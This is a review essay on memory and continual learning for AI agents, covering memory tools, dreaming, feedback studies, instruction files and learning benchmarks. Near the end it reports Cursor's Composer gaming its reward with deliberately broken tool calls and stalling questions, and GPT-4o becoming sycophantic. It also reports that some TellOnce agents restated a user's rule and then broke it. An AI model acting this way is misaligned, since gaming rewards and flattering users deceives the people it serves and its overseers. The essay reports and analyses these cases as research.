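An episode preserves details whose importance may become clear only later, but an agent has to draw the general lesson from it again in every future session. *Agentics* (theahura, 2026), a report by a software developer whose company had built a product around searchable transcripts, found no benefit on programming tasks from letting agents search their past sessions, provided they had other forms of context. The company had reason to want the opposite result. Code and documentation may already contain most of what a finished session established.

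ReasoningBank, introduced by Siru Ouyang and colleagues in 2025, stores rules instead. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes a few short items, each with a title, a description and advice, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. On the 187 shopping tasks, it completed 46.5% with rules from successes alone and 49.7% with rules from failures added. That difference is only six tasks, but it suggests that the method can work with a fallible judge, at least when the judge's mistakes aren't all in the same direction.

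A growing collection of rules needs upkeep, but having the model rewrite the whole collection after each task can discard useful lessons. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). In one run, the accumulated notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

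Their own method makes small additions to a list of lessons instead of asking a model to rewrite everything. One model call attempts the task, a second examines the attempt for lessons, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. Ordinary code merges the additions into the list, and a separate pass removes near-duplicates. For the shop, the teapot case would add one entry about list prices and leave the bundle rule next to it untouched. On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated phone and web apps, the method raised a DeepSeek agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Agents on AppWorld get a good deal of feedback about whether their code worked. Zhang and colleagues warn that without such feedback, their method can make the agent worse.

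An agent can also store lessons as programs, which don't depend on the model applying a rule correctly each time. An early example is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft. Voyager had GPT-4 write a short program for each new task, such as making a tool, and then ran it. If a second call to GPT-4 judged that the task had succeeded, Voyager saved the program and a description in a library so that later programs could reuse it. To test whether the library was useful elsewhere, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs with the library, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting, and in two of three runs without it, after an average of 36.

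Voyager mostly added programs, whereas *Memento-Skills* also repairs them. Each of its skills is a folder of written instructions and code. When a task fails, the agent tries to identify the skill responsible, rewrites it and tests the new version before saving it. The system scored 66.0% on GAIA and 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 52.3% and 17.9% for a version that did not improve its skills this way. The gain was larger on the exam, where many questions share a subject and a skill has more chances to be reused. Like Memento, the system can also train the component that selects what to use.

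### Memory in products

Commercial systems mostly use ordinary files. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a memory tool released with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sends requests to create, read, update or delete files in one directory, and the developer's software carries them out, so the developer decides where the files are stored. The same release added context editing, which clears old tool results from the context.

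On an internal test of searching tasks, memory and context editing together improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the improvement came from removing text. Adding memory raised performance about 8% above the level reached with editing alone. Anthropic gives no figure for memory alone.

Anthropic's hosted agents have had memory in public beta since April 2026 and "dreaming" as a research preview since May, according to the online guide *Claude Managed Agents*. Memory stores can have different permissions, so agents might be allowed to read but not change an organisation-wide store, and to write freely to a single user's store. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and an operator can restore an earlier version. In the shop, a manager who found a bad refund rule could trace it to the conversation that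 produced it.

Dreaming runs between sessions. A model reviews the stored notes and past transcripts, corrects notes that don't match the transcripts, merges duplicates and writes new notes. *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) describes a similar feature for Claude Code, whose memory had tended to accumulate stale and contradictory details. Anthropic has advertised a talk on how memory and dreaming turn its hosted agents into "self-learning systems", which matches Letta's position in the dispute over what counts as learning.

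OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also generate memories from earlier conversations. It does this in the background and saves them as files on the user's computer. OpenAI advises keeping rules that must always apply in a project's instruction files, so that they don't depend on these memories.

### Anthropic's memory experiments

Anthropic published its most detailed evidence on these designs in November 2026. The company uses "agent memory" to mean knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. 机器之心 explains that the term excludes weight changes, in-context learning, and compaction, in which Claude summarises old messages so that it can continue the same job in a fresh context window.

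**The database task.** Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a new session, and only a directory of notes carried over. After each answer, Claude learned the correct one and could write a note. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to close the loop by Anthropic's standard, meaning that it tested its guesses and turned the results into rules for later questions. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the research, gives these average scores:

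| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

These are large gains over a proper stateless baseline. The newer models gained less from memory only because they did better without it; their scores with memory were about the same as Opus 5's. The agent always learns the right answer in this task, so it doesn't have to do the hardest part of judging.

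Instructions about how to use memory helped weak models and could hurt strong ones. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses almost doubled its score. Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of their gain from memory. The Opus result fits the ReasoningBank result, in which rules from successes produced most of the improvement.

Claude also played *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which badges mark a player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and most of these files soon went out of date. At one point it began a fourth set of "main" folders, then created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game.

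Claude Fable 5 had four badges and ten files at the same stage. Some reports count nine files because they leave out global.md, which sat above the two folders that held the rest. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the two memories at about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules about how the game works, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position.

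The comparison illustrates good and bad note-taking, but it doesn't measure how much the notes mattered, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have gone further than Sonnet 3.7 even with Sonnet 3.7's notes, or with none. Not all of Fable 5's rules were well supported. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once, and saved the new timing as a remedy for repeated failures. Catching depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule.

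A better-controlled part of the Pokémon work began with a wrong note about the map. To cross Mount Moon, a player enters a cave on the west side and comes out on the east. Near the western entrance are a building called the Pokémon Center and a ledge that drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude wrongly noted that the building was on the east side. When it next left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, marked Mount Moon as finished and walked off the ledge. Landing on the earlier road was evidence against the note, but the navigation tool did not show the drop, and Claude, still relying on the note, decided that it had only gone too far west.

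Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained this note. Claude compared its notes with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It then went back through the mountain with the corrected notes and reached Cerulean City, the next destination. In the run with the original notes, it fell from the ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the city. This is a single mistake in a single game, but the two runs show the effect of a repair much more directly than the comparison between models does. The repair was possible because the harness had kept the raw transcript, which suggests that old episodes can be useful even when searching them during a task doesn't help. Dreaming can only check a note against the transcript, so it would not catch the error if the supervisor had typed the wrong refund on Monday.

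The last group of tests used dreaming to build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and scored the answers against a list of required points. With the wiki alone, Claude met 13% of the points after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. With ordinary search of the files and no wiki, it met 53%. With both search and the finished wiki, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

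The wiki was therefore useful alongside search but a poor replacement for it. Whether it is worth building depends on how many questions people will ask. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens (an invented figure), people would have to ask 6,400 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build, although a company might still build it for the better answers. The test also fits Anthropic's own definition of memory only loosely, because the agents were reading a company's files in advance rather than learning from tasks they had done.

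Tests on legal documents gave a clearer idea of when such a wiki helps. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where searching a single file could usually find the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. On a third, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes. It had recorded nearly everything while barely distilling it, much as Sonnet 3.7 had done with its 413 files.

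## Verdicts and corrections from people

In Anthropic's database task, Claude received the right answer after every question. Agents at work rarely get such clear feedback. People accept a result, change it, complain about it or say nothing, and the agent or its operator has to work out what that means.

### What ordinary use reveals

Suppose the refund agent knows only that the right amount for the cushion is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 90. If the supervisor rejects $40, the agent can rule out one of the 90 amounts and gains log₂(90/89), or about 0.016 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the supervisor instead types $30, the agent can rule out the other 89 amounts and gains log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits.

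These figures measure only how far each signal narrows down Monday's answer, not how much it helps with Tuesday's mug.

| Signal | In the shop | What the agent can infer | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The supervisor approves a refund | The amount was good enough | Whether the supervisor checked it |
| Complaint | A customer writes "that's wrong" | Something went wrong | What went wrong |
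| Edit | The supervisor changes $40 to $30 | Where the error is, and the right value | Why it is right |
| Review | A manager writes that the agent ignored the set price | What kind of mistake it was | Which other cases it covers |
| Standing instruction | "Refund the item's share of the price paid" | What to do in future | How to apply it to a teapot set |

Programmers' acceptance of an agent's code is plentiful feedback, but it is hard to interpret. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents. About 59% of the code that the agents wrote ended up in the programmers' projects. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, and 55.9% where person and agent shared the writing. But the code from the sessions with the higher share also introduced about three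 times as many security flaws per line, so the programmers may have accepted more of it because they checked it less.

Silence is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds, even if the user has only stopped to answer the phone.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code users pushed back or interrupted the agent in 50.2% of prompts. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, separates pushback into corrections, interruptions and changes of direction. It counts a question expressing doubt about the agent's choice as a correction. People also edit the code directly. *SWE-Touch* (2026) points out that such an edit contains information about location and intent, but the agent still has to notice the edit,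 and the user may be wrong.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions for breakdowns that led a developer to object. Of the fixes shown in the logs, 91.49% followed the developer's pushback and 2.99% were made by the agent unprompted. This comparison is biased against the agents because it excludes mistakes they caught before anyone objected. The logs also omit cases where developers quietly repaired the code themselves.

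Their figures for consecutive sessions are more relevant to learning. When a session had a breakdown, the next session on the same project also had a breakdown 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. Agents that forget corrections would produce this pattern, but so would difficult projects and demanding developers.

### The banking study

In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues published an experiment that controls the feedback much more tightly. It uses the banking part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-5.2 plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent talks to the customer, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

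Each version of the agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The control could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The second version also had a memory, and after each attempt it was told only whether it had succeeded. The third was told this too, and after a failure it also received the correct sequence of actions and a list of how its own actions had differed.

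After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". In the version with verdicts only, the agent didn't know the right answer after a failure, so it could only write a warning about what to avoid. In later conversations, the agent had to search the memory itself.

The last column of the table shows how often the agent passed a task again on the next attempt after passing it once.

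| Model and condition | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) | Pass repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's memory | 28.9% | 51 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |
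| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's memory | 31.4% | 46 | 78% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The version with corrections solved 9, 18, 16 and 23 tasks in the four rounds, while the control solved 6, 7, 5 and 7. The gap was wider after the first round, which is consistent with an effect of memory.

The small gain from verdicts is unsurprising, because the agent nearly always fails. At a success rate of 6.4%, a verdict of failure provides about 0.1 bits of information, and a verdict of success about 4. Tablan and colleagues expect a stronger model to gain more from verdicts, since it would have more successes to save, but they did not run the verdict condition on Sonnet.

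Tablan and colleagues also report that corrections enabled Mistral to solve 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved, while verdicts enabled it to solve five. The figure of 22 somewhat overstates the effect of corrections. The per-task results show that Mistral solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it had received any correction on that task, and solved 13 only once in four attempts. Tablan and colleagues also selected these tasks because the control had failed them every time. Given four more attempts, the control would probably have solved some of them too.

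The figures for repeated passes also need to be compared with a control, because an agent without memory will repeat its successes on tasks it finds easy. Mistral's 65% with corrections is barely above the control's 61%, so it is hardly evidence of retention. The 88% with verdicts is stronger evidence, although it rests on only 26 passes. Perhaps an agent that saves what it worked out for itself is saving things it can do again, whereas a correction may describe something the model can't reliably do. For Sonnet, the difference between 83% and 70% is larger than chance would readily explain.

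In the transfer experiment, each model could read the other's finished memory but not add to it. On tasks that only the memory's writer had previously solved, the reader succeeded in about 31% of attempts in one direction and 32% in the other, though the second figure comes from only seven tasks. Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than it had with its own, even in its final round.

### Objections to the banking study

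Tablan and colleagues conclude that ordinary feedback is enough for a frozen agent to learn continually. Their experiment supports part of this.

Because every task comes back three times, the agent may just be storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation, and that another model can use the rules. But stored answers would also help another model. The first-round scores are better evidence because they come from before any task was repeated. By the last tasks in that round, the agent's memory held rules from most of the others, yet over the whole round Mistral with corrections solved 9 tasks to the control's 6, and Sonnet solved 26 to 22. Differences this small could be chance, so the experiment gives no sign that a lesson from one task helped with a different one, though the result still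 holds for requests that recur. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for lessons to transfer.

The corrections also contain the answer, and the software requires the agent to keep it. If a rule leaves out a decisive value from the correct solution, such as an amount or the name of a card, the software rejects the rule and lists what is missing. The gain from corrections therefore shows that Mistral and Sonnet can find a supplied answer and apply it to a fresh conversation, but not that they can diagnose an error. This objection doesn't apply to the verdict condition, where the agent received no solution, but the gain there was smaller, at 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2).

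The feedback is never wrong, because a program compares the database with the known result. Real feedback may be late, missing or mistaken, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use, although this doesn't cast doubt on the mechanism. Mistakes would be especially harmful because the agent has instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule labelled "VERIFIED", except when merging it with another verified rule. If the supervisor had typed $35 by accident, the same instructions would have protected the wrong amount. The memory system has functions for resolving conflicts and ranking rules by trust, but the experiment did not test them against false feedback.

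Tablan and the two other researchers all work for The Memory Company, whose memory system the experiment used. That is a reason to examine their choices closely, but not to disbelieve the scores, which a fixed program produced and the researchers published task by task. The most important gap is that the control received no feedback, so the study can't show whether the company's product does better than a plain text file containing the same corrections. They also ran each condition only once.

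### When the agent has the correction and ignores it

In the shop, a supervisor's correction may concern how the agent works rather than what the answer is: "always check the order before replying", for example. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied corrections of this kind. They took cases from real coding sessions in which an agent had gone against a user's wishes, and built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent now complied. These are the averages for six models:

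| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 31.6% |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks as it worked | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules for the agent made no difference, so retrieval was not the main obstacle. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the job. Checking the work against the rules helped more than any way of presenting them.

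TellOnce turns a user's correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, an automatic check. If the check fails, the software can block the action or ask for a revision. Zhou, Guo and colleagues let simulated users correct the agent on one set of tasks, froze what it had learned, and tested it on different tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 100% of the tested preferences without memory, 81.5% with the best competing method, and 39.2% with TellOnce. Task scores stayed about the same.

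Unlike the banking study, this one shows corrections carrying over to new tasks. But the agent carried over a user's preference, which needs less generalising than a method for solving problems. Much of the improvement probably comes from the software that checks the agent's work.

### Who closes the loop?

A team at Microsoft gave more of this work to people. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a shared file of rules that coding agents load at the start of every session. When a reviewer finds a mistake, the engineer who receives the comment asks whether the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere. If it could, the correction becomes a rule. Over about four weeks the file grew from 5 rules to 18. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, and the others came from automated reviews, failures in live systems and the agents'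 own analysis.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found no recurrences in 74 "exposures" after the rules took effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exposures came from only 11 sessions, each counted once for every rule already in force. Some sessions involved investigating incidents or tidying the repository, so the agent may have had no opportunity to make the mistake. There was also no comparison group of sessions without the rules, so nobody knows how many recurrences to expect.

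The title calls these agents self-improving, but when a reviewer finds a mistake, the engineer decides whether it contains a general lesson. When two rules about releasing a network connection contradicted each other, people found the conflict during a review and narrowed one of the rules. The feedback loop is closed, since the agents' errors change their later instructions, but it runs through people. By De Houwer and Hughes's distinction, an engineer typing in a rule is closer to programming than to learning. If the engineers left, the agents would keep the old rules but lose the main source of new ones.

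That matters to anyone who expects the agent to keep improving with less supervision, but it needn't bother the team, which wants better code and may be happy to spend an engineer's time on it. An operator can find out by recording, for each new rule, who noticed the error and who wrote the lesson.

### Instruction files

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents a project overview and standing instructions. Two controlled studies suggest that these files change what agents do without making them noticeably better at completing tasks.

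Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by a model lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%. The agents responded to the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the higher cost.

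Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and Codex real tasks from three repositories and scored 288 runs with tests that the agents couldn't see. With a context file, Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. When Khatri examined the near misses, the agents had usually lacked engineering skill, not information about the project. In one case, the agent chose the right kind of optimisation but made an error in building it. The study is small, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

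A file can still save work. One repository's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. According to Khatri, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found that agents finished sooner and produced less output on the same tasks when they had a file.

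These results don't contradict TellOnce's, because hidden tests check whether the code works, not whether the agent followed a team's rule about log messages. The studies also used the files the projects already had, so they provide little evidence about a file like Microsoft's, which is built up from an agent's own mistakes.

### Users learn too

People and agents adapt to each other. The supervisor may learn to mention that an order was a set, and the agent's refunds will then improve even if the agent remembers nothing.

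Anthropic's March 2026 report on how people use Claude found that long-standing users attempt more valuable tasks and have more successful conversations. According to The Decoder, their success rate is about 5 percentage points higher than newcomers', and about 4 points higher after controlling for the kind of task, the model, the purpose and the country. Some of this gap may exist because people who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject.

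A before-and-after comparison mixes these effects. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 70% over three months. To separate the causes, the operator can give some experienced users an agent with an empty memory and some new users an agent with the full one. If the first group succeeds 64% of the time and the second 66%, the users' skill accounts for 4 points of the rise and the memory for 6. The banking study avoids the problem because its simulated customers learn nothing between rounds.

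A fall in complaints is ambiguous for the same reason. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The models may have improved, but users may also have become more skilful or checked the work less.

### Providers that train on users' reactions

All the feedback described so far ends up in notes, rules or people's heads. Providers can also use it to train the weights of the next model, so one user's reaction can affect the answers everyone gets.

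On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

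The tests before release failed to stop it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because they included the same kind of rating that had helped to cause the problem. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it in training and approve of it again in the trial. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

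OpenAI's repair changed both the model's context and its weights. On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On the Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

Cursor runs a much faster version of this loop. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains Tab, its code-completion model, on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. In 2025 Cursor reported that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

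Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in five-hour cycles. In each cycle, it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs tests before release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These measures are similar to the user reactions that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be.

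Composer also found ways to earn rewards without helping anyone. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

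Users now respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to come later and less often as agents spend hours on a task before anyone looks at the result, but they expect each verdict to cover a finished piece of work.

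## Benchmarks that test improvement with experience

In live use, an agent's score can rise because its users have become more skilful. A benchmark can rule this out by removing the users, but a high or rising score still doesn't show that the agent has learned.

Suppose the shop tests its agent on ten old refunds, and it gets two of the first five right and four of the last five. If the last five happen to be easier, such as single items sold at full price, an agent with no memory would show the same improvement. A high score doesn't show learning either, because a model that already knows how to divide the price of a set will do well from the first refund. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex and fairly obscure card game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from the previous year,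 but only because they started higher, and Epoch saw very little evidence that any model improved with practice.

Running an ordinary benchmark's questions in sequence doesn't make it a test of learning. In a talk transcribed as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa gives the example of a mathematics competition. The problems share no structure, so solving one hardly helps with the next, and an agent that fails to improve may have had nothing to learn.

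### Gain and normalised gain

A better test runs the agent twice on the same tasks, once carrying its experience forward (stateful) and once as its own stateless baseline. The gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

where r is the score. A task's difficulty affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. Here are two agents with invented scores, each on its own series of four tasks:

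| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, stateless | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Agent A, stateful | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Agent B, stateless | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Agent B, stateful | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Agent A's score more than doubles only because its tasks get easier, so its gain is zero. Agent B's tasks get harder, but its score stays the same because its experience helps more with each successive task.

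Different tasks use different scales, so Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If the maximum is 1, agent B's normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. Experience brought it a quarter of the way from its baseline to a perfect score.

Dividing by the room left for improvement can exaggerate small changes near the top of the scale. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 has a normalised gain of 0.5, which is twice agent B's, although its score rose only a third as much. An agent that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 has a normalised gain of −1. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) notes that the measure needs a separate stateless run and a baseline below the maximum, and reports scores against a fixed reference instead.

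Gain can also flatter an agent that starts badly. Asawa accepts this objection and recommends looking at gain, total reward and cost together.

### Six domains with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, consists of six series of tasks. (Tencent and Fudan University's similarly named benchmark, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes, tests whether a model can use new knowledge supplied in its context.) Each series has a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but shouldn't know from training. The agent also gets some feedback, and its starting score has to leave plenty of room for improvement. Two or three specialists reviewed each series for realism and for whether experience ought to help. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) lists what an agent can reuse:

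| Series | Tasks | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How the tables connect and how they encode values |
| Software repairs | 19 | Layout of the code, testing routines, contributors' conventions |
| Disease studies | 20 | Features of a population that each study shows only in part |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's habits and changes of strategy |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth patterns that products and locations share |
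| Radio monitoring | 90 | Transmitters that go silent for long periods |

In the database series, the agent answers questions about product reviews from tables with obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. A good note about prices can therefore save queries and raise the reward on later questions about them. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes column formats, making some of the agent's knowledge wrong. Anthropic's memory experiments also used a database task.

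The radio series isolates the value of memory especially well. The agent has to report every channel that transmitters use, including those silent in the current scan, and its score is the overlap between its report and the true set of channels. New kinds of transmitter become visible after 30 and 60 scans. Without memory, an agent can report only the channels in use during the current scan, and all twelve systems on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard total about 19.8 out of a possible 90. With memory, their totals range from 19.8 to 46.2. Because the totals without memory are nearly equal, this spread comes from how well the systems used earlier scans.

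### Full context against dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the entire history in the context for as long as it fits. A notepad has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) maintains the growing list of lessons described earlier. These are the averages over the six series, with the cost of one full run:

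| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |

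Normalised reward compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience, so it measures how well a system performs overall. Both columns matter because a system like the Sonnet notepad can improve a good deal from its own starting point but finish barely above the GPT-5.4 baseline.

The best system kept everything in context. ACE achieved about a third of that system's gain at twice the cost, but the two used different models. When both used GPT-5.4, full context still gained more than twice as much as ACE for less than a third of the cost.

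Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems is too broad, because Mem0 matched full context on the same model at the same price. The uncertainty is also large, at ±9.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 with full context. On the leaderboard's revised figures, Mem0 moves ahead of GPT-5.4 with full context (22.4% to 18.9%), Claude Code ties with full context on Sonnet at 24.1%, and the GPT-5.4 notepad's gain doubles to 15.6%. ACE's result is still poor, at 7.7%, but the order of the leading systems is too uncertain to guide a choice between them.

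The averages also combine very different results across series. With full context, Sonnet improved most in the sales and radio series, and those gains appeared early. In the database series, experience mainly prevented severe failures. The stateless agent's reward often fell to zero, while the stateful agent's stayed above a minimum level. Poker and software repairs showed little gain, and the disease studies showed almost none. The specialists thought the disease studies were learnable, but the agents seemed to follow misleading correlations.

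Asawa describes one failure in the sales series. An agent forecast sales of bed frames in New York and learned that its forecast was too high. It lowered the forecast and learned that the new one was too low. It then went back to the first number, although its context contained all the information it needed to choose a number in between. In the disease series, another agent dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to "a different study schema", although no other schema existed.

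### Measuring stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts when conditions change partway through a series of tasks. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions and can rely only on what it learned before. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, before the next change.

In the database series, question 21 is the first after the migration. Suppose a hypothetical agent's gain is 0.05 on that question and averages 0.30 over the next nineteen. This agent carried over little from the old tables but adapted quickly to the new ones. Another hypothetical agent, with a gain of 0.20 on both measures, retained more of the knowledge that still applied but learned less after the migration.

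Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning, while full context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The results give some support to using notes, since Sonnet gained less in total with a notepad than with full context but kept more of what it learned when conditions changed.

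The stability score rests on few observations, because each run has only one first task after each change. It also doesn't measure whether an agent retains old skills, since the database never changes back. An agent could do well on question 21 and still have forgotten how to use the original tables. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* comes closer to testing retention. It adds tools, skills and specialist agents to the harness in stages and retests the agent on tasks from earlier stages. The model's weights stay the same and the agent carries no experience forward, yet adding these components can make it fail tasks it used to solve.

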